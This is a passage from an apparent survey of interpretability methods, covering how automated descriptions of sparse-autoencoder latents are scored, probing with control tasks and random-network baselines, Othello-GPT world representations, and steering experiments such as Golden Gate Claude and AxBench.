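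Examining only the highest activations can also mislead. Bricken and colleagues noticed that many neurons seem to respond to one thing at their highest activations but respond to several at lower ones, so they took examples from 11 equal intervals between zero and the maximum activation.

Newer procedures combine these precautions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate articles for writing descriptions and for testing them, and takes both sets of examples from all levels of activation. Two language models each test the descriptions the other wrote. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 10 documents to write a description and 50 to test it, and the judge must predict how strongly each document activates the latent, not just whether it does.

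### False positives and false negatives

A description can be too broad or too narrow, and a single score doesn't show which. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad because it also predicts activations in "bus stop", while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses every "won't stop". Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the feature, and it falls when the description is too broad. Recall is the share of activating texts that the description covers, and it falls when the description is too narrow.

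In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) measured false positives and false negatives for 300 of the GPT-4 descriptions with simulation scores of at least 0.8. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit a description, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron activated. To find false negatives, they searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether it fit the description. Precision was 0.64 and recall 0.50, even though these descriptions were in the top 0.6% by simulation score. A neuron described as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. The descriptions still carried information, since their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, while descriptions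 paired with random neurons scored zero.

Huang and colleagues also explain how a bad description can get a high simulation score. A neuron might activate only on "2000" but be described as activating on "the years 2000 and 2001", which is half wrong. The simulation test uses five top-activating passages, which all contain "2000", and five random ones. The error can show up only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the description will nearly always get a perfect score.

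How rare a feature is also affects what a good score means in ordinary use. Suppose a feature is active in 1 of every 1,000 passages, and its description is right 95% of the time, both when the feature is active and when it is not. In 100,000 passages, the results would be as follows.

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Description predicts activation | 95 | 4,995 |
| Description predicts none | 5 | 94,905 |

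The description predicts an activation in 5,090 passages, but only 95 of them have one, so its precision is about 2%. In a detection test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, the same description would have a precision of 95%. For its precision to reach even 50% in ordinary text, the description could wrongly predict an activation in only about one in a thousand inactive passages. A test with 50 inactive passages is far too small to measure an error rate that low.

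### Coffee and coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) checked descriptions of SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Another language model, o4-mini, had written the descriptions, which came from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAEs. Some descriptions matched the latents' activations well. For example, a latent in layer 18 described as "mentions of coffee and related terms" activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activation rose as sentences came closer to the topic.

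A latent in layer 29 is described as "references to coffee", but it activates on the token "coff" and therefore also on "coffin". Steering it downwards suppressed "coffin" as well. A latent described as "the word 'Morocco'" activates on "morsel" and "morals". Another, described as "exposure to hazards or influential experiences", responds to exposure in photography. A latent described as "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" activates on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" alone, apparently because it responds to whatever follows "cup of" or "drank".

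"References to coffee" might still do well in an ordinary detection test, because most words with "coff" in everyday text are about coffee. To choose between "coffee" and "words with coff", a researcher needs text for which the two descriptions make different predictions, such as "coffin" and "espresso". This is the discriminant test that Campbell and Fiske asked for. It may also be that only the label is wrong, since "words with coff" would describe the latent quite well. Ronge and colleagues reply that the aim was to find human concepts, and a string of letters is not one.

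A larger discriminant test covered the five latents in layer 18 whose descriptions mention coffee. For each latent, it used ten terms that fit the description particularly well, such as "WiFi" for the one about cafés. If the descriptions captured real differences, each latent should have been the most active of the five on the terms chosen for it, but only two were.

The strangest case is a latent described as "discussions or mentions of climate change" that is active on more than 96% of all tokens. That figure counts even very weak activations, so text about climate change may still activate the latent most strongly, but the description leaves out nearly everything else that activates it. Ronge and colleagues present all of these cases as examples, not as a representative sample, so the cases show that wrong descriptions are easy to find but can't be used to estimate what share of descriptions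 are wrong.

### How automated descriptions perform now

Estimating that share requires scores that are themselves reliable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 latents at a time while changing one part of the procedure. They report the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

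The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes when the procedure varies. An ICC of 1 means every feature keeps its score, while 0 means the scores contain no stable differences between features. These results are for the Pythia model with 160 million parameters.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
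| Source of the text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Rewording a description made little difference to simulation and detection scores, but drawing new examples from the same text changed the ranking of features almost completely. The ten or twenty highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with those on another about as much as chance would predict. Scores have more reason to change when the text comes from a different source, since some features really are specific to, say, program code. But the scores were also unstable between two collections of general web pages.

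Averages over many features hide this. The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text. A claim about the average latent in a dictionary can therefore be reliable even if the scores of individual latents are not. Comparisons between kinds of SAE are less reliable, because scores varied more with the choice of procedure than with the design of the SAE.

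In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) asked whether a judge could do well without the description. In the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores for GPT-2, passages where the feature is active have about 1.9 highlighted tokens on average and inactive passages about 3.6, because of how the software places the highlights. A rule that only counts highlights reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 on 500 features, once Chen supplied the number of highlights that inactive passages get. The language models that read the descriptions had reached 0.838. When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of highlights, the counting rule fell to chance, but the score of one of the judging models barely changed, so that model had not been relying on the count. Chen did not find that published rankings of features are wrong, but a score of 0.84 is hard to interpret unless researchers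 also report what a counting rule would score.

Chen then built a cleaner simulation test for 49 features, using passages of web text cut at random points. When Jev, a commercial model, predicted activations from the real descriptions, the average correlation was 0.331, compared with 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled among the features. The descriptions clearly contain information about the features, but the predictions account for only about a tenth of the variation in activation (0.331² ≈ 0.11). Some of the shortfall comes from the simulator rather than the descriptions, since Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 0.194 on the same test. On 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons from 2023, GPT-4's original simulations average 0.160.

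### Ratings by people

Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement more than any automated score. One of them rated 412 activation intervals from 162 latents and neurons without knowing whether each came from a latent or a neuron. The rating reflected the rater's confidence in an interpretation and how well the examples fit it. The median rating for latents was 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median for neurons was 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis. The difference is large, but it rests on a single rater who was also an author.

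Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, made a similar comparison with 481 participants and two networks that classify images. They compared neurons with directions learned by non-negative matrix factorisation, which, like an SAE, rewrites activations as sums of directions from a list. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a learned direction, and nine that activated it very little. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine, so a guess would be right half the time.

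| Experiment | Learned directions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ResNet50, with matched categories | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG16, with matched categories | 81.5% | 77.1% |

In the original task, if all the low-activation images showed monkeys, participants could rule out a new picture of a monkey without noticing what the high-activation images had in common. Colin and colleagues therefore matched the categories, choosing low-activation images of the same kinds of object as the high-activation ones. After looking through the trials, they judged that this worked only partly. Even so, learned directions had an advantage in all three experiments. The advantage is in how easily people recognise a shared pattern, which participants never had to put into words.

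Researchers also use people to check the language models that do most of this testing. In *C²R* (2026), three people did the same task as GPT-5-mini on 30 latents, predicting whether each latent would be active in a passage. Their answers matched the model's 97.3% of the time, but the latents' scores based on their answers had a correlation of only 0.74 with those based on the model's. Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when one answer is much more common than the other, because two raters who nearly always say "inactive" will agree on most passages whatever they read.

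Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each answer. If both raters pass 60% of descriptions, pₑ is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.8 is strong.

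In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers judged whether the interpretations of 40 SAE latents were plausible, without seeing each other's ratings or the automated scores. They agreed on 92.5% of the latents, with a kappa of 0.826, which implies they would have agreed on about 57% by chance. When they had to choose a relation label for each latent, agreement fell to 70% and kappa to 0.576.

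Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the answers are the same. If each rater had passed 38 of the 40 latents and rejected a different two, they would have agreed on 90% of the latents, but kappa would have been −0.05. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) therefore recommends always reporting the percentage of agreement alongside kappa. Neither number measures whether the raters are right. For example, two people who had read only neuron 221's Quora sentences could easily have agreed that the neuron was about songs.

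## Probes and comparison with untrained networks

In probing, researchers pick a concept and look for it in the activations, rather than starting from a neuron or latent and looking for a concept that fits it, as they do when labeling features.

To build a probe for French, a researcher runs many labelled sentences through the network, saves one layer's activation vector for each sentence, and trains a small separate model to predict the label from the vector. The network itself does not change. A linear probe computes

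score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

where h₁ to hₙ are the activations. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b so that the score is positive for French and negative for everything else. The researcher then measures accuracy on new sentences. The weights define a direction, so a linear probe that works also supplies a candidate for the network's French feature. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network in its own right and can pick up patterns that no weighted sum can.

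A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that later layers use it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a probe that predicts from one layer's activations whether a chatbot will refuse a request. The probe can succeed even if that layer doesn't compute refusal. An earlier layer might detect that the request mentions weapons, which could affect the probed layer's activations and cause the refusal by a different route.

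### Control tasks and selectivity

The probe itself, rather than the network, may also have learned the task. If the activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as "singular noun" or "adjective".

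The control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, with the same tag frequencies as in the real data, so "cat" might be tagged as an adverb wherever it appears. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
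|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, small | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, small | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the full-size nonlinear probe does nearly as well on random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The small versions pass everything through only ten intermediate numbers, which leaves less room for memorising and barely reduces accuracy on the real task. When the task was to predict which other word each word depends on grammatically, one nonlinear probe did slightly better on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

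A probe with low selectivity could have memorised its answers, but low selectivity doesn't prove that it did. Selectivity can still change how a comparison is interpreted. Linear probes reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained layer that took ELMo's word vectors as input. ELMo's second layer is hardly better than the untrained layer by accuracy alone, but its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6 for the untrained layer. Words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on something other than word identity.

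*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task because it always gives "love" the same tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb in real text. The control therefore rewards pure memorisation and does not resemble a language task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, so a probe that is complicated or needs a lot of data gets a worse score.

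Researchers still use control tasks, and they now design them around the specific shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation vector from a model's written-out reasoning will produce the right result when patched into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the success labels among vectors from the same position, so position predicts the labels as well as before but nothing else in the vectors does. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of about 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

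### The Othello network

The best-known probing study, *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, solely to predict the next move in games of Othello. In this board game, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The training data was 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares, such as C4 or H6. The model was not given the board, the disc colours or the rules.

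After training, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also removed every game that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, from the training data and retrained the model. Its error rate on the usual test games was still only 0.02%, so it had not simply memorised games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained copy of the network. With nonlinear probes, the error fell to 1.7% on the trained network but stayed above 25% on the untrained one. This comparison matters more than the 1.7% itself, because a probe that could work out the board from the moves alone should also have done well on the untrained network. They concluded that the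 network represents the board, but that the representation is "nonlinear in an essential way".

To test whether the network used this representation, they adjusted its activations partway through the computation until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They then compared the model's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both wrong and missing moves as errors. The average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method worked even for boards that cannot occur in a real game, where it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

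Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used probes on the same network to distinguish the discs of the player about to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"), instead of black from white. The table gives each probe's accuracy at its best layer.

| Probe | Categories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
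| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The choice of categories matters because a linear probe can't compute a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let s be +1 for a disc belonging to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when s × t = +1 and white when s × t = −1. A linear probe given s and t can only compute a weighted sum, a·s + b·t + c. If the sum is positive for black discs, then a + b + c and −a − b + c are both positive, and adding them gives 2c > 0. If it is negative for white discs, then a − b + c and −a + b + c are both negative, which gives 2c < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions. Such a probe can still recognise empty squares, which make up about half the board on average over a game. If it guesses the colour of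 the rest, it will get about 75% of squares right, which is what the linear probe scored.

The right categories also made it simpler to change the network's representation of the board. Li and colleagues had needed many small adjustments guided by their probe, but Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction at each layer. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's colour this way, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. They also found components of the network that draw on only one player's earlier moves, as one would expect if the network tracks "mine" and "yours".

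Li and colleagues' measurements were correct. Black and white are the obvious categories for a person looking at the board, and the network does represent them nonlinearly. But a researcher who had tried only linear probes for black and white might have concluded that the network had hardly any representation of the board. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is absent, since the researcher may have chosen the wrong categories. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" and give the example of a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. It represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance is what appears in Newton's law of gravity. Whether the researchers found a simple feature in Othello-GPT depended on their choice of categories, but the probe and the interventions could still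 have failed after they chose "mine" and "yours".

Even here, the board representation does not explain all of the network's behaviour. Late in a game, the network often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where a probe can read the whole board correctly. It may be using simpler rules when few squares are left, although changing the board representation still changes its predictions at that stage. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a one-layer version of the network predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of larger versions. Changing that representation showed that the network was not using it to predict moves, which a probe alone could not have shown.

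### The dead salmon

Both Othello papers also report results from probes on an untrained network. This is a null control, in which the same analysis is run where the claimed feature should be absent. The standard warning about leaving out such controls is a 2009 neuroscience study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans in the usual way. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of measurements in a scan. If each measurement has a 5% chance of a false positive, 10,000 of them will produce about 500 false positives.

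*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on a version of BERT with random weights. The network's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative, and a probe predicted the review's sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove many of the weak correlations but not the probe's success, which is real even though it has nothing to do with training.

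The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against stated alternatives. The researcher runs the same method on B randomised copies of the network and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, p is 1/101, or about 0.01, if none of them matches the real network. If seven do, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The formula is valid for any number of copies, and 20 are enough to get p below 0.05 if none matches.

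When the paper applies this test to the real BERT, probes for sentiment do much better than guessing at every layer, but the difference from 100 randomised copies is not statistically significant at any layer. For parts of speech, the difference is significant only in the middle layers. The sentiment probe's accuracy is therefore no evidence that training put information about sentiment into BERT, although BERT may still contain it. The probe may also work on randomised copies because words like "awful" remain detectable after passing through random layers.

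Besides randomising the whole network, researchers can randomise a single part of it, shuffle the labels, or use a copy from partway through training. Each of these comparisons tests a different claim. According to the paper, researchers should state which questions their explanation is meant to answer, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured error. For a linear probe, the question is which label goes with which input, the possible explanations are all weighted sums, and the error is the share of wrong answers. Researchers should then report how uncertain the result is and which alternatives it rules out. These requirements don't apply to exploratory work, because its purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

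The paper describes many of the fixes for these faults so far, such as limiting the size of a probe, as statistical remedies that researchers adopted one at a time. This is its reply to the objection that the faults belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. Better statistics cannot solve every problem, though. Suppose two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Switching off either one alone changes nothing, so the results fit "the network uses A" and "the network uses B" equally well, however many times the experiment is repeated. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which would not happen if only B mattered.

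### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Researchers can set up a random baseline for an SAE by randomising either the network under study or the SAE itself. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the network. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. They then trained SAEs on the activations as usual. Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions for 100 latents from each SAE and scored them with the fuzzing test.

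In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The gap between the two versions was wider in smaller models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separate a trained one-layer model from a random one. As a further control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that "coffee" had a different vector at each occurrence. Scores then fell to near chance.

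The latents themselves were not alike. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token i. A latent that activates on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that activates equally on eight has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the randomised ones it tended to be lower and did not rise, so most of their latents were detectors for one or a few tokens. Such latents are easy to describe, which helps explain the high scores. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models, only that average interpretability scores do not show it.

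In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE. Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. In one baseline, the decoder's directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder learns. In another, the encoder stays random. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

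The paper reports that these baselines match ordinary SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding a single latent that tracks a given concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. In the editing test, researchers change latents so that, for example, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

However, the closest matches mostly come from the soft-frozen version, which is far from random. A direction of length 1 with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value is 0.8 times the old direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular one, which training can set. That learned part is large, since two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions usually have a similarity of about 0.02. The stricter baselines did worse on several tests. With a fully random decoder, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The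 share of the activations' variation that the SAE could reconstruct fell from 0.85 to 0.58, compared with 0.79 for the soft-frozen version. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

The single-latent test is the worst at distinguishing trained SAEs from random ones. In one comparison, an SAE with a fully random decoder scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. The test picks whichever latent best separates the examples, and with 73,728 to choose from, almost any concept will be tracked by some of them by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs, and suggest that any new kind of SAE should clearly beat these baselines.

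### What an untrained network passes on

An untrained network is a strange kind of null control, because it is not empty. Suppose its input already has the form that an SAE looks for, x = Dz, with z mostly zeros. A random layer multiplies this by a table of random weights W, which gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active. An SAE trained on the output may therefore find much the same structure as one trained on the input. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, and in Heap and colleagues' small experiments random networks seemed to make their inputs even sparser. So when an SAE trained on a random network produces a latent for "coffee", the label may be correct even though the network did not learn that feature.

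These results can therefore weaken a claim that a network learned to represent something, but not a claim about what activates a latent, which can be equally true or false in a random network. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) counts a representation as learned only if no equally simple function could recover the same information from the input. By this standard, Othello-GPT's representation of which squares are occupied doesn't count as learned, because a weighted sum of the moves gives the same information. Its representation of the discs' colours does count, because the colours depend on all the captures so far.

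Other claims are still supported, but in a weaker form. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a test of whether Pythia's 160-million-parameter model represents where places are. A linear probe for latitude and longitude reached an R² of about 0.45 on the model's word vectors alone, and still reached about 0.38 after those vectors passed through random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end of the network, but most of the result was already available in the word vectors. The word vectors are also learned in training, so the model as a whole may well have learned some geography. However, the comparison shows that the later layers cannot be credited with all of it.

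Average interpretability scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found the network's own features. Evidence about a particular latent can be stronger. A latent that activates on thousands of different French words, and only in later layers, would be harder to explain by random weights than one that activates on "coff".

Showing that a network uses a feature requires intervening on it. Interventions on Othello-GPT's board representation did much better than no intervention. But the partly random SAEs also scored well at editing facts, so interventions also need a stronger baseline, such as an equally large change along a random direction.

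## Changing a feature and watching the output

To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers change it while the network runs and compare the output with that of an ordinary run. For an SAE latent with value z and direction d, the common ways of doing this share one formula:

h′ = h + (z* − z)d

Here h is the original activation vector, z* is the latent's new value, and h′ is what the later layers receive. The same formula works for a direction that does not come from an SAE, if d has length 1 and z is the value of h along d.

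The methods differ in where z* comes from. In ablation, it is 0. In steering, the researcher chooses it, often a very large value. In activation patching, it is the value the same feature had on a different input. In the toy layer from the first section, the activations were (6, 11, 4) and the French latent was 10. Ablating that latent leaves (0, 3, 4), the recipe latent's contribution. Steering it to 100 gives (60, 83, 4), a vector nearly eight times as long as the original. Patching in a value of 4 from a text with less French gives (2.4, 6.2, 4).

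*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that control robots, ablates latents in this way because the method leaves unchanged the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. It also multiplies latents by a number α (z* = αz). Setting α to 0 ablates the latent, 1 leaves it unchanged, and anything above 1 amplifies it. Multiplying cannot switch on a latent whose value is 0, so researchers have to use addition to make a concept appear where it was absent.

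Each method supports a different claim. The table uses the distinctions from *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) between a feature controlling a behaviour, being sufficient for it, and being used for it.

| Experiment | What a change in behaviour supports | Why there might be no change |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The feature is necessary on these inputs | Another part of the network carries the same information |
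| Steering | The feature can control the behaviour at this strength | The strength or layer is wrong |
| Patching in a value from an input that shows the behaviour | The feature is sufficient, to the extent that the behaviour appears | The behaviour also needs other features |
| Patching in a value from an input that lacks the behaviour | The network uses the feature in normal operation | Another part of the network carries the same information |

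An ablation that has little effect is therefore hard to interpret. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports ablating 300 SAE latents one at a time and measuring calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The average change was 0.0125 percentage points. Other parts of the network may have compensated for each ablated latent, or none of the latents may have mattered much.

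### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known steering experiment comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The highest activations of one latent were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also activated on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data was all text.

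The researchers then clamped the latent to 10 times its maximum activation, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put the altered model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model recommended spending $10 on the bridge toll and wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

The researchers had chosen the label by looking only at what activates the latent, so its effect on the output was a real test of the label. But ordinary text does not push the latent to 10 times its maximum. The experiment shows that the latent can control what the model writes about, but it doesn't show what the latent does at its normal values. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, objects that the label fits only very high activations. A typical text that activates the latent is irrelevant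 to the bridge by Anthropic's own rating scale. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the partial answer that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour the most.

Two other experiments from the same paper are stronger evidence because their predictions were more specific. One latent activated on many kinds of programming error, such as misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers clamped it to 3 times its maximum on correct code, the model wrote an error message. When they clamped it to −5 times its maximum on faulty code, the model wrote the result the code would have produced without the fault. Another latent activated on functions that add numbers. When the researchers clamped it to 5 times its maximum, the model gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. A large random disturbance might make a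 model write nonsense, but it would be unlikely to make the model add instead of multiply. The clamped values are still far from normal, and the negative one is impossible without intervention because an SAE's latents are never below zero.

### Layer, strength and context

Ronge and colleagues, whose coffee latents appeared earlier, also tried steering Llama 3.1 8B. At a steering coefficient of 2, the coffee latent that worked best changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. At −2, a sentence about a Swedish breakfast drink grown in Brazil no longer mentioned coffee. A latent for regret and sadness made the model continue even a prompt about summer sorrowfully.

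Other results depended on the settings. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and had little effect in late ones. The right strength varied between latents, and some had no noticeable effect below a coefficient of 10. A latent for the health effects of coffee produced "coffee" at 5, but produced tea first at 6, and at 8 the grammar began to break down. With a tennis latent, the model's stated favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A latent labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" produced the American robin at every strength tested.

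The latent labelled as exposure to hazards also suppressed the word "exposure" in a sentence about camera settings, so using it to remove talk of hazards would also have changed text about photography.

These are selected examples, and the paper shows one continuation for each setting. The text generation was partly random, so the detour through soccer may be partly due to chance. Even so, the examples show that a single successful demonstration, at a strength chosen because it worked, is weak evidence of how a latent will behave elsewhere.

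### Comparison with prompts and probes

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on 500 concepts, using two Gemma 2 models. The concepts were descriptions of SAE latents from Neuronpedia. For the detection test, a language model wrote texts with and without each concept, including difficult cases that used a related word in another sense. The metric is AUROC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a text with the concept than to one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5.

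For the steering test, another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. An answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores 0. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half.

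| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Asking the model to include the concept worked far better than steering with an SAE latent. Stronger steering also made answers follow the instruction less well, regardless of the method.

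Counting the words in a text, without looking inside the network, gave a detection score of 0.914, so a score of 0.94 is weak evidence about what the network represents. Choosing the latent with labelled examples instead of by its description raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so many of the descriptions were poor guides to their latents. This change did not improve steering. The linear probe was nearly the best detector but one of the worst at steering, so a method that detects a concept well may still control it poorly.

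In a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that SAEs come close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark when researchers use labelled data both to select and to label the latents. Much of the gap in *AxBench* may have come from the choice of latents rather than from the SAEs. In any case, the benchmark measures how useful a method is for control. Prompting easily scores highest, even though a prompt is not an internal feature. A latent could also play a real part in the network's normal computation and still be a poor tool for steering.

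### Dose-response

Steering experiments need to test a feature at several strengths, including the values it takes on ordinary text, because its effect can differ from one strength to another. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post, gives a small example. It reports 4,697 transcoder latents that were active on a prompt about Jordan, the basketball player, but not on one about Batkin, a name the model did not know. Transcoders resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output instead of rebuilding its activations. The post then describes switching these latents on in the Batkin prompt at several strengths.

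| Strength | Probability of "basketball" for Batkin |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.4% |
| 1× | 8.7% |
| 2× | 12.5% |
| 5× | 1.6% |
| 10× | 0.6% |

On this one prompt, the latents appear to promote "basketball" at 2× but suppress it at 5×, so testing only one strength can be misleading.

Che and Li ran a more careful version on two latents that Ferrando and colleagues had published for Gemma 2 2B. One is more active on names the model has information about, such as well-known films and cities. The other, the unknown-name latent, is more active on names it has no information about. Steering with the unknown-name latent using the original method raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. This method adds a vector about twice as long as the activation vector at every token from the name to the end of the prompt.

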